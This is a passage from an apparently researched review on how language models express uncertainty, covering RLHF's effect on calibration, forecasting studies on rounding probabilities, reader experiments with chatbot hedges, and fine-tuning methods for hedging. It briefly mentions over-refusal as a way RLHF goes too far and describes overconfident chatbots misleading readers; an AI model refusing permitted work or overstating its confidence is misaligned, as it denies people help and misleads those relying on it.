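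Training can also narrow the range of a model's underlying probabilities, and more careful wording can't recover the detail that is lost. Proskurina and colleagues measured how widely each model spread its probability over the answer options, on a scale where 0 means that one option gets all of it and 1 means that every option gets the same share. The spread fell in all nine comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, it fell from 0.43 to 0.13, which is like going from a 72–28 split between two of the four options to a 96–4 split.

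The base model can help recover some of the lost information. Tan and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B read the chat version's answers, and used its average probability for the tokens in each answer as the confidence in that answer. On trivia questions, the calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.03. On a harder set of questions, it fell from 0.53 to 0.30, which is still very poor.

The chat version may itself retain part of this information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern in base models' internal activity that is linked to the confidence they state. Strengthening or weakening the same pattern in the chat versions also changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested. The overconfidence may therefore arise when the model puts its confidence into words, rather than because training erased the signal.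 But this result doesn't show that the signal accurately distinguishes many levels of confidence.

Leng and colleagues also tried to repair the reward. In one of their two methods, the training algorithm first scores the answer without its confidence line, then adjusts that score:

reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for better-than-average answers and lowers it for worse ones. On the common-sense questions, this cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error from 0.17 with standard RLHF to 0.05. AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the model's ratings became more realistic overall but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

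This experiment supports the idea that rewards influence stated confidence, but the formula is flawed if the goal is to get finer levels. The reward is linear in s, so a model does best by stating 100% when it expects its answer to score above average and 0% when it expects a below-average score. As with the unsquared penalty described earlier, the best strategy uses only the two ends of the scale.

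### Where a habit of "maybe" could come from

The rewards described here push models trained with RLHF towards only one of Tversky's three settings. Given the average scores that Zhou and colleagues measured, a model would get the highest reward by making a plain statement, however unsure it was. A reward model that rewards high confidence scores encourages the top rating every time, and right-or-wrong grading encourages an answer every time. Together they would produce the near-certainty pattern, but none of them explains why a model would say "maybe" too often.

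One possible explanation is that training teaches models to be cautious. Developers may include sample answers that stress disagreement among experts, or raters may prefer careful wording on medical, legal or political questions. A model trained this way could learn to write "may" or "some experts believe" whenever a subject seems risky, even when the evidence is clear. Its hedges would then depend on the topic rather than on how likely the claim is.

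There is little direct evidence that training on human preferences makes models give more noncommittal answers, such as "maybe" or 50%. Lambert discusses over-refusal as one way RLHF can go too far, but refusing a request differs from answering it with "maybe". Schoenegger and Park suspected that RLHF had pulled GPT-4's forecasts towards 50%, but they had no version from before RLHF to compare it with. The later study, in which forecasts by four models from 2024 clustered around 50%, also lacked this comparison.

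The evidence from the ChatGPT headlines in the study by Belem and colleagues is also ambiguous. Training the model to be cautious could explain why it weakened the claim about vaccination and autism, but not why it strengthened the one about climate change. Both changes bring the headlines closer to what most scientists think, so the model's existing beliefs explain them at least as well.

None of the comparisons between base and post-trained models found heavier hedging after training, but they were unlikely to. They used exam questions, trivia and common-sense problems with settled answers, where a model has little reason to be cautious. A better test would compare versions of an open model such as Olmo2 from each stage of training. Researchers could count the hedges in each version's answers about contested and uncontroversial subjects, choosing questions so that its intrinsic confidence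 was similar on both. If training in caution causes heavier hedging, hedges should become more frequent on the contested subjects after the relevant stage and stay about as frequent on the others.

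## Evidence on whether finer grades help: forecasting records and reader experiments

If preference training leaves a model with fewer confidence levels, the loss matters only if the missing levels carried information that someone could have used. Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence on whether finer levels carry information, because participants gave numerical probabilities and organisers recorded the outcomes. Experiments with readers, including readers of chatbots' answers, provide evidence on whether people can use that information.

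### What rounding costs a calibrated forecaster

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster faces events whose chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An event with chance p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which averages 1/6, or 0.167. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so distinguishing between these events can improve the score by at most 0.083.

Reporting r for a belief of p adds (p − r)² to the expected score, as shown earlier. As in the roundtrip test, the best way to use k levels is to report the midpoints of k equal stretches of the scale. The average squared distance from the midpoint is one twelfth of the squared width of the stretch, so the expected score is

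1/6 + 1/(12k²)

A similar calculation gives an AUROC of 5/6 − 1/(3k²).

| Levels the forecaster can use | Added to the Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 only | 0.0833 | 0.500 |
| 25 and 75 | 0.0208 | 0.750 |
| 0, 50 and 100 | 0.0208 | 0.781 |
| 17, 50 and 83 (the best three) | 0.0093 | 0.796 |
| Seven, equally spaced | 0.0017 | 0.827 |
| Every multiple of 10 | 0.0008 | 0.830 |
| No rounding | 0 | 0.833 |

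The first few levels give most of the gain. The best three levels give 89% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, and seven give 98%. Tversky's three settings give only 75%, the same as two levels at 25% and 75%, because two of the three are at the ends of the scale, where few beliefs belong.

The later gains are also hard to detect. On these assumptions, a forecaster would have to answer about 290 independent questions before the average loss from rounding to the best three levels reached two standard errors, and about 1,600 for the best seven. A study with a few hundred questions can easily miss a real loss from rounding to seven or more levels.

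### Rare events and other scores

Assuming an even spread of chances makes coarse levels look better than they often are. With seven equal steps, the lowest level is 7%, which covers everything up to 14%. A forecaster who believes 1% and reports 7% adds 0.0036 to the expected Brier score, the same as one who believes 44% and reports 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about six times as much expected penalty as the second. Rounding the 1% down to 0 adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, but it makes the expected logarithmic penalty infinite.

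Using the Brier score amounts to assuming that the people who use a forecast have thresholds for acting spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose a precaution costs t and prevents a loss of 1 if an event happens. It is worth taking when the event's chance, p, is greater than t. Someone who hears r instead of p chooses wrongly only if t lies between the two, and the expected loss from that mistake is the difference between p and t. If people's values of t are spread evenly, the average loss is (p − r)²/2, which is half the Brier penalty.

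The Brier score therefore treats every threshold for action as equally common. People deciding about insurance, evacuation or a drug's rare side effects often have thresholds close to zero. Suppose a precaution is worth taking above a 2% chance. Someone relying on a model that reports 7% for everything below 14% will always take it, even when the real chance is 0.1% and the precaution costs 20 times what it saves on average. These people need several levels below 10% and have no use for most of the levels between 40% and 60%.

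### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test on real forecasts. It uses the records of the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock and Mellers ran in a forecasting tournament. From 2011 to 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes/no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The project randomly assigned some people to work in teams and some to receive an hour of training in probability. Each year it called the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters".

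The researchers wanted to know how much accuracy these forecasts would have lost if their authors had used the vocabulary of US intelligence reports. Since 2015, the official scale has had seven grades:

| Phrase | Official range |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

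An alternative version from the National Intelligence Council, which writes some of the US government's main intelligence reports, divides the scale into seven equal parts. Many reports use fewer levels than either version. Verbs such as "we judge" indicate little more than that a claim is probably true, which amounts to two levels. Low, moderate and high confidence amount to three. The 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election included a guide to the seven grades, but its key judgements used none of them. Two agencies had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and one had "moderate confidence".

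Friedman and colleagues replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range and measured how much the average Brier score rose on each question. The table gives the mean rise over all questions, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Official seven grades | Seven equal steps | Three equal steps | Two equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
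| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Every group did worse with three levels than with seven, and the best forecasters lost the most. The largest percentage losses are easy to misread because they come from questions on which the original score was almost zero. A forecast of 98% for an event that happens scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 83% raises the score to 0.028, about 70 times as much, but this is still far better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The medians better represent a typical question.

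The two seven-level scales differ only in where their levels fall, yet superforecasters lost 40% on average with equal steps and 6% with the official ranges. The official scale has narrow levels at the ends, so "almost certain" becomes about 97%, while the top equal step becomes 93%. Superforecasters had good reason to give many extreme forecasts, and the equal steps pulled these towards the middle. The lesson for designing a model's scale is to add levels near 0 and 100 before adding any in the middle.

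### Which forecasts and forecasters gain from precision

The losses from rounding varied along the scale in the same way. Rounding to seven equal steps worsened superforecasters' scores by an average of 86% for forecasts in the top and bottom steps, and by 2% in the middle step. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, and improved it by 7.5% under logarithmic scoring. Many ordinary forecasters were overconfident, and a scale that stopped at 93% partly corrected this.

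Overconfident models could benefit in the same way. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, which gives those ratings an average Brier score of 0.21. Lowering them all to 93 would reduce the score to 0.19, and lowering them to 79 would reduce it to 0.17. This gain comes entirely from lowering the ratings, not from having fewer levels, so recalibration can achieve it without merging levels that should stay separate.

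Easy questions do not explain the results. Friedman and colleagues separated out the near-certain forecasts that people made in a question's last two weeks, and divided the rest into three groups by time horizon. The findings were much the same in each group. The region or topic of a question also did not predict how much precision it could support.

To compare questions and people, the researchers looked for the smallest number of equal steps to which forecasts could be rounded without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Questions needed 6.1 steps on average, and 42% needed more than seven. Superforecasters averaged 11.3. The simplest of the study's statistical models gives an estimate of about 3.6 for a man of average age and skill who was never a superforecaster. Tversky's joke is therefore roughly right for ordinary forecasters if it concerns how many levels carry detectable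 information, although they used many more numbers than that.

After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that an hour of training raised the figure by about 0.65 steps and working in a team raised it by about half a step. Education, numeracy and four measures of thinking style made no clear difference. People who answered more questions had higher figures, partly because small losses become statistically significant only with enough data.

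The same problem affects all of these counts. A threshold of 3.6 means that the data were not enough to reliably detect a loss from rounding to four levels, not that a fifth level contained only noise. Ordinary forecasters are less accurate, so they lose less accuracy from rounding and the loss is harder to detect. Their true number of useful levels is probably higher than the estimate.

Equal steps also work badly near the ends of the probability scale. Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points treats 98% and 99.99% as the same, although the first means one failure in 50 and the second means one in 10,000. Measuring precision by counting equal steps will barely reflect a forecaster's ability to tell these apart. Researchers could instead round the odds, or add small random changes to them and see how quickly the score gets worse.

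### Does using finer numbers make a forecaster better?

A passage of *Superforecasting* quoted by Econlib (2015) reports that forecasters who chose to use single percentage points were more accurate than those who used multiples of 5, who were in turn more accurate than those who used multiples of 10. When Mellers rounded existing forecasts, superforecasters lost accuracy even from rounding to the nearest 5 points, while ordinary forecasters lost little.

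The second result is better evidence that the extra digits carried information, because the first could arise if careful people both think harder and write 63 instead of 60. Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, points out the same ambiguity in forecasts of the US economy. More than half of the professionals' probabilities that output would decline in the current quarter were multiples of 10. Rounding was associated with lower accuracy, but this may be because weaker forecasters round more.

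Friedman and colleagues counted how often each forecaster avoided multiples of 10 and compared this with the number of probability levels the forecaster could usefully distinguish. After accounting for skill, they found no clear relationship between the two. A habit of writing numbers like 63 is therefore weak evidence that the final digit carries information. This is a problem for one of the methods in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, which gives more weight to people who use such numbers. The best forecasters do use them more often, but anyone, including a language model, can produce them without knowing anything extra.

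The number of probability levels hardly matters when forecasters are badly miscalibrated. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* examined forecasts by the scientists in charge of trials. Between 94% and 98% of their answers were multiples of 5, apart from a few fractions and near-certain values. On average, the scientists gave a 72% chance that a trial would finish on time, but 13% of trials did. That 59-point gap adds about 0.35 to the Brier score, while rounding to the nearest 5 adds about 0.0002.

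### Estimating in words and in numbers

Everyone in the tournament gave numbers, which the researchers converted to coarse scales afterwards. This may misjudge the effect of words, because people may think differently when choosing between "likely" and "very likely" than when choosing a percentage. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* by randomly assigning 208 national security officials, mostly US military officers, and 1,561 members of the public to use either words or percentages.

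Each person judged 30 statements about facts, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and five about the future. Half the people answered in percentages, and the rest used seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". To compare the two fairly, the researchers converted all the answers to the same seven values before scoring them.

The people who used numbers were less accurate, with Brier scores 14% higher among officials and 11% higher among the public. They gave more extreme answers. Among officials, their answers averaged 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. This greater certainty accounted for the whole difference in accuracy.

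The size of the effect depends on what the phrases meant to the people who chose them. If "remote" means about 3%, as surveys suggest, rather than the midpoint of a 0 to 14% range, the gap shrinks to 6% for officials and 4% for the public. The gap also came mainly from the weakest participants. Among people who scored better than the median, the format made no significant difference.

A verbal scale thus limited the effect of poor judges' overconfidence, as coarse steps did for ordinary forecasters in the tournament. Training may be a better remedy. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a later study of 1,894 national security officials in which two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

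Words have another disadvantage, which a single round of judgements cannot reveal. Mellers argues in *Returns to Precision* that nobody can score a phrase for accuracy, and that forecasters cannot improve without a score. An organisation can get round this by giving each phrase an official numerical value, but then it is scoring numbers and relying on writers to keep to the official meanings.

### False precision

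Many intelligence officials oppose percentages because they fear readers will mistake a subjective guess for a scientific measurement. The National Intelligence Council has given this reason for avoiding them, and the Defense Intelligence Agency stated in a 2015 memorandum that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood in its reports. If the fear is justified, a commander who reads "65%" should be more willing to act, and less willing to wait for more information, than one who reads "likely".

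In another experiment from the 2017 paper, Friedman and colleagues described a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local security forces. Some participants read the chances in words and others in numbers, and all rated their support for acting and for waiting on a seven-point scale. Numbers did not consistently make people more willing to act. Among the 208 officials, support for acting was about the same in both formats. In a second group of 199 officials, who read only the hostage case, numbers lowered average support for acting from 5.3 to 4.5 and raised support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1.

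This is good evidence against the specific fear, but it doesn't show that numbers make people more prudent. The researchers replaced "unlikely" with 35%, although the survey average they cite in the same paper is 16%. In the hostage case, "unlikely" described the chance that the raid would kill or injure civilians. Anyone who understands the word in the usual way would have thought the numerical version described a more dangerous mission, and that could explain some of the caution.

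Verbal forecasts can also create an impression of precision. *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* compared verbal forecasts, probabilities and predicted vote shares, alone and in combination, in an experiment on a French presidential election. A verbal forecast alone narrowed the range of vote shares people thought plausible for Emmanuel Macron, even though it included no figure. The effects of the formats and combinations varied between candidates, so the experiment doesn't show that any one is best.

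For a chatbot, the concern about false precision is strongest when the digits come from habit. When Sun and colleagues asked models for three decimal places, the ranking of cases got worse, so a reader who trusted those digits would have been misled. But the extra digits caused the problem, so this result is no reason for a model to use three levels when it can support seven.

### Readers who understand a word differently

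Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman and colleagues recount that the officer who wrote this meant that the odds were not very good, but Kennedy thought they were favourable.

A finer verbal scale can make such misunderstandings more frequent, since readers interpret neighbouring phrases in overlapping ways. The Defense Intelligence Agency's list contains 34 terms, and few readers will remember how each differs from the next. The survey of seven languages showed that a single reader can clearly distinguish only about four hedges.

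Better-chosen phrases help somewhat. In two studies reported in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) drew up lists of phrases based on evidence of how people interpret them. Readers understood these lists better than the official ones of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. An organisation that sets its own definition of "likely" has to overcome the meaning its readers already give the word.

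Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions of likelihood because a number removes most of the doubt about what the speaker intended. Kennedy's successors would have learned more from "unlikely (about 15%)" than from either "unlikely" or "a fair chance". Adding a number also lets a model express more than four levels of likelihood without a separate phrase for each.

### What readers do with a chatbot's hedges

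Unlike the experiments described so far in this section, Zhou and colleagues' game about obscure capital cities had people judge a chatbot's reliability for themselves. An imaginary AI called Marvin began an answer with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and the player chose either to rely on it or to look the answer up later. In the first version, 25 people saw only these openings, without the answers or any feedback. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, nearly 90% when it was a plain statement, and about 10% when it expressed doubt.

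Readers therefore take a plain statement as the highest grade of confidence, whatever the model's developers intend. A model can convey high confidence without saying "I'm certain", but it needs hedges to convey anything lower.

Another three groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. In one group, Marvin sounded certain only when he was right and doubtful only when he was wrong, and players made the correct choice 97% of the time. In the other two groups, five of the first 20 answers were misleading and none of the last 30 were.

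| Marvin's behaviour in the first 20 rounds | Correct choices in those rounds | Correct choices in the last 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded certain in five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Sounded doubtful in five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Players recovered completely after using an underconfident AI, but not after using an overconfident one. Those who had used the overconfident AI also began to misread its expressions of doubt. They relied on answers it marked as doubtful 9% of the time, against 3% in the comparison group, although all of those answers were wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the bottom 20% of players by performance, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the difference between 86% and 98% is large, and suggests that a few confident mistakes early on can make good hedges less useful later.

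The game shows how well two grades can work, but gives little evidence that a third would help. In the version without feedback, Zhou and colleagues also used phrases between certainty and doubt, and people differed greatly over whether to rely on them. This may be partly because, with equal gains and losses, a player should rely on any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right, and "fairly sure" doesn't make clear whether the chance is above 50%.

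In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) also tested a middle grade. They showed 301 people explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's ratings had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities on the same questions. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, so their ratings had a much larger calibration error than the models' probabilities.

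The researchers then had the models write explanations saying that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People gave clearly different ratings to the three. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's probability, the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording already matched it. Both the calibration error and the gap in AUROC shrank, but neither disappeared.

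Readers evidently understood three grades and judged the answers better because of them. The study didn't compare three grades with two or seven, so it can't show where the benefit ends. The arithmetic suggests that a fourth or fifth grade would add little, since the best three-grade scale already gives a calibrated speaker with evenly spread beliefs an AUROC of 0.80 out of a possible 0.83.

Better judgement did not lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions, where people also had to choose an option themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence left their accuracy unchanged. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's own answers to those questions. The participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and they had no way to check.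 Finer grades help only people who can act differently at each level. Players in the capital-city game could look up the answer, so hedges helped them score points.

### Clutter and yes-or-no decisions

A reader who wants to know when a bridge opened may not want a probability with every date. Simpler figures can also be easier to use. *Psychological AI* describes an experiment in which people read news articles with either exact or rounded numbers, such as 28,752 or 30,000 students. On average, those who read the rounded numbers later recalled figures closer to the exact ones than those who had read the exact numbers. They were also better at estimating a percentage from the figures.

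This supports light rounding of a model's probabilities. If the probabilities are evenly spread, rounding to multiples of 10% adds 0.0008 to the expected score, while rounding to 0%, 50% or 100% adds 25 times as much. A model can still use 1%, 2% and 5% for unlikely events.

Hedges can also be short. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the shortest answers gave only the chosen option and how sure the model was, and had a median length of nine words. The long explanations had medians of 64 to 115 words. They made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If developers want to remove clutter, the evidence supports cutting long explanations before short statements of confidence.

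Many decisions are yes or no. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether the chance of rain is above some threshold. Two levels would be enough if the model knew that threshold, but it usually doesn't, and people's thresholds differ. By the arithmetic of Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme, an answer is worth relying on above 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, as in the game with Marvin, and above 90% if a mistake does nine times as much harm. A student checking a quiz answer and a nurse checking a dose may ask the same question, but the nurse needs a higher threshold, and a model that marks only the 50% line doesn't show whether its answer meets it.

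### What developers ask of their models

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated, acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and not convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. In practice, this rules out habitually stating 60% and 99% beliefs in the same plain way but leaves open how many grades Claude should use, although a strict reading would rule out any rounding.

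Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express uncertainty or qualify their answers when a question goes beyond what they know, and do so more prominently when a mistake could have serious consequences. The Spec's ranking of outcomes, from best to worst, is a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking gives a model a reason to hedge only if confident mistakes are bad enough. Suppose a confident right answer scores 4 points, a hedged right answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. If the model has probability p of being right, a confident answer scores 4p on average and a hedged one 1 + 2p. Hedging is then never the best choice, because answering confidently is better when p is above 50% and not answering is better when p is below it. If a confident wrong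 answer scores −2 instead, the ranking is unchanged, but hedging is best when p is between 50% and 75%. Even then, all hedges score the same, so a model that followed the ranking alone would have no reason to distinguish a 55% answer from a 70% one.

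## Training experiments with examples hedged to match confidence

Developers can teach a model to hedge by fine-tuning it on answers that express a suitable amount of doubt. How many degrees of likelihood the model can learn to express depends on how many the examples contain and how well each hedge matches the model's confidence.

### Early experiments with three labels and five

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) described one of the first of these experiments in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. They put trivia questions to BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. People then gave each reply one of three labels, much like Tversky's settings, depending on whether it admitted not knowing, expressed doubt or sounded confident. More than a quarter sounded confident, but only 13.7% of these were right.

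The researchers trained a classifier to predict, from the chatbot's internal activity, the probability that an answer was right. They also fine-tuned the chatbot to rewrite its answer to express confidence, doubt or ignorance, as requested. The classifier's probability determined which of the three the system requested, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that made confident answers right most often. These were 0 and 37.5%, so the system reduced the classifier's range of probabilities to two levels, requesting confidence above 37.5% and doubt below it, but never an admission of ignorance.

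The share of confident answers that were right rose to 38.9%, but the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 in 3,793 replies. The published figures imply that the original chatbot gave about 80% of its right answers confidently and the adjusted one about 15%. If replies are rated only as confident or not, the AUROC fell from roughly 0.77 to 0.57. Part of the fall arose because nearly a third of the original replies admitted not knowing, which made them easy to tell from right answers. Still, the adjusted chatbot's wording as a whole was a weaker guide to which answers were right, even though its confident answers were more reliable.

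In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic questions, each followed by GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right, so an easy question in a hard group got too low a label. One version of the training expressed the labels as percentages, and another used five words, each covering 20 percentage points.

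GPT-3 learned to express five levels of confidence using labels that did not describe confidence. Lin and colleagues used the names John, Sam, Matt, Dan and Tom because these worked slightly better than labels running from "lowest" to "highest". The table gives the Brier scores on types of question that were not in the training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Percentages | Five words | Same confidence every time |
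|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting | Questions with several right answers | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.341 |
| Adding and subtracting | Multiplying and dividing | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.153 |
| Multiplying and dividing | Adding and subtracting | 0.170 | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| Multiplying and dividing | Questions with several right answers | 0.363 | 0.305 | 0.401 |

A scale of five words did better than percentages in three of the four comparisons. The percentages were probably less fine-grained than they looked, because GPT-3 seemed to produce only numbers from its training examples. It was also underconfident on the questions with several right answers, which were easier for it than its training questions.

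GPT-3 did almost as well without fine-tuning when the prompt contained 50 examples. That is too few to teach it which sums are hard, so it probably had much of this information already and needed to learn how to express it.

A later experiment with GPT-3, reported in *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), had less success with ordinary hedges. Researchers taught the model to add a marker of doubt when the probability of its top token was low. Its answers were right 74% of the time with the marker and 83% without it. When they taught it markers of certainty instead, accuracy was 79% with or without the marker.

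### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

The BlenderBot and arithmetic experiments matched confidence to correctness, so they needed questions with known answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, match hedges to intrinsic confidence instead, which requires only a set of questions and the model itself. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has five steps:

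1. The model answers each of 5,654 questions ten times. The questions ask for facts such as who directed a film or where someone was born.
2. For each answer, a small language model counts how many of the other nine do not contradict it. That share is the confidence in the answer.
3. The researchers look up the share in a table of nine hedges, based on a review of how people interpret probability words.
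4. Another language model rewrites the answer to include the hedge. In a cheaper version, a template adds a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end.
5. The researchers balance the examples over ten bands of confidence and fine-tune the model on them.

Six of the nine levels are shown here, with the number of agreeing answers that leads to each.

| Agreement among the other nine | Range in the table | Hedge |
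|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10% | Impossible |
| 2 | 20–30% | Unlikely |
| 4 | 40–55% | Possible |
| 5 or 6 | 55–70% | Likely |
| 7 | 70–80% | Quite likely |
| 9 | 90–100% | Certain |

Suppose a model is asked ten times who directed the film *Anything Else*, and it names Woody Allen seven times, Nora Ephron twice and Rob Reiner once. Each Allen answer agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, so its training example reads "It is likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*." Each Ephron answer agrees with one of the other nine, or 11%, so its example uses "almost impossible". The Reiner answer agrees with none, so its example uses "impossible".

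The researchers kept the unpopular answers as possible training examples because they wanted to change the wording without changing how often the model gives each answer. In one model they checked, the mix of answers shifted very little, and with the hedge at the end it shifted less than when they only reworded the prompt.

### Faithfulness and accuracy after tuning

The table shows how three open models scored on the faithfulness measure described earlier, using questions of the same kind as the training questions.

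| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to hedge | Tuned, hedge woven in | Tuned, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

OLMo2 13B did nearly as well on two other sets of factual questions, Natural Questions (0.76 with woven-in hedges) and TriviaQA (0.77).

Many of the tuned model's hedges must suit the answers they accompany. The model scores 0.78, but because its hedges vary a great deal, assigning the same hedges to its answers at random would score only about 0.63. Sounding half sure of everything would score 0.75, so the model's gain may look small when compared with that baseline alone.

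Training lowered accuracy on the three question sets by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the original OLMo2 13B under an ordinary prompt, and by 1.8 to 6.9 points compared with the original model when asked to hedge. The test only checked whether the right name appeared in the reply, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would count as right if he did direct it.

Eikema and colleagues also compared words with numbers. To get the numbers, they attached a small network that predicted the model's confidence from its internal activity, rather than teaching the model to write percentages. The network scored 0.78 to 0.81 on the three question sets, against 0.76 to 0.78 for hedges woven into the answers. Numbers had little room to improve on hedges, since perfect use of the nine hedges would score only about 0.03 below exact numbers.

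All three models came from a checkpoint before preference training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new habit would survive that stage.

### What limits the grades

The tuned OLMo2 13B uses all nine hedges, but unevenly. On the film and biography questions, it marked 34% of its answers "impossible", 20% "almost impossible" and 16% "somewhat doubtful". The other six hedges accounted for 2% to 8% each. This distribution has about the same entropy as using six levels equally often, compared with two to four levels for the confidence ratings that Dai and Wang collected from larger models.

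The concentration at the bottom is partly justified, because the model got only 22% of these questions right, but it produces strange answers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the tuned model replied that it was "unlikely" to have been Bryan Elsley, even though he was its best guess. A reader would take this as a denial. The table comes from studies of what probability words mean, and a word that suits an improbable event does not necessarily suit a weak guess. For the lowest levels, "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would convey the same confidence more naturally.

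The number of samples limits the grades as well. With nine other answers to compare, agreement can take only ten values, from 0 to 9 out of 9, and each value is a rough estimate. If the model would agree with an answer 70% of the time in the long run, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 9) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 points, which is wider than most of the levels. The right hedge at 70% is "likely", but an example would get it only 44% of the time. It would get "quite likely" 27% of the time, "very likely" 16%, "possible" 7% and "certain" 4%. Cutting the error to 5 points would take 84 comparisons.

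Some of this noise cancels out in training, because the model sees thousands of examples and can learn the typical hedge for similar questions. Neighbouring grades are still hard to tell apart. This may affect natural-sounding answers with middling confidence most. The tuned model wrote "unlikely" in only 3% of answers, although the network that predicted numbers put 23% in that range.

The table also determines which phrases the model uses. When the researchers substituted nine other phrases, from "highly improbable" to "definite", the score was 0.80, slightly higher than before. As with GPT-3's arbitrary names, the model learns whatever mapping the examples contain. Developers could therefore choose phrases that readers understand well, or add finer levels near certainty, where the present table uses "certain" for everything above 90%. Finer levels would need many more samples, since nine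 comparisons cannot distinguish 95% from 99%.

### Hedges written by other models

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using five levels of confidence, each covering 20 percentage points. They too sampled ten answers per question and used the agreement among them to assign a level. They paired the questions with sentences written by GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than rewriting Qwen's own answers. The training set had 8,000 pairs but only 200 different questions, all from SimpleQA.

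| Measure of confidence | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: calibration error | NQ-Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Wording when asked to hedge | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary wording after fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. On SimpleQA, it helped less than asking the original model to hedge. Refusals may again account for some of the gain in AUROC, because the training sentences for the lowest confidence level were refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I don't know".

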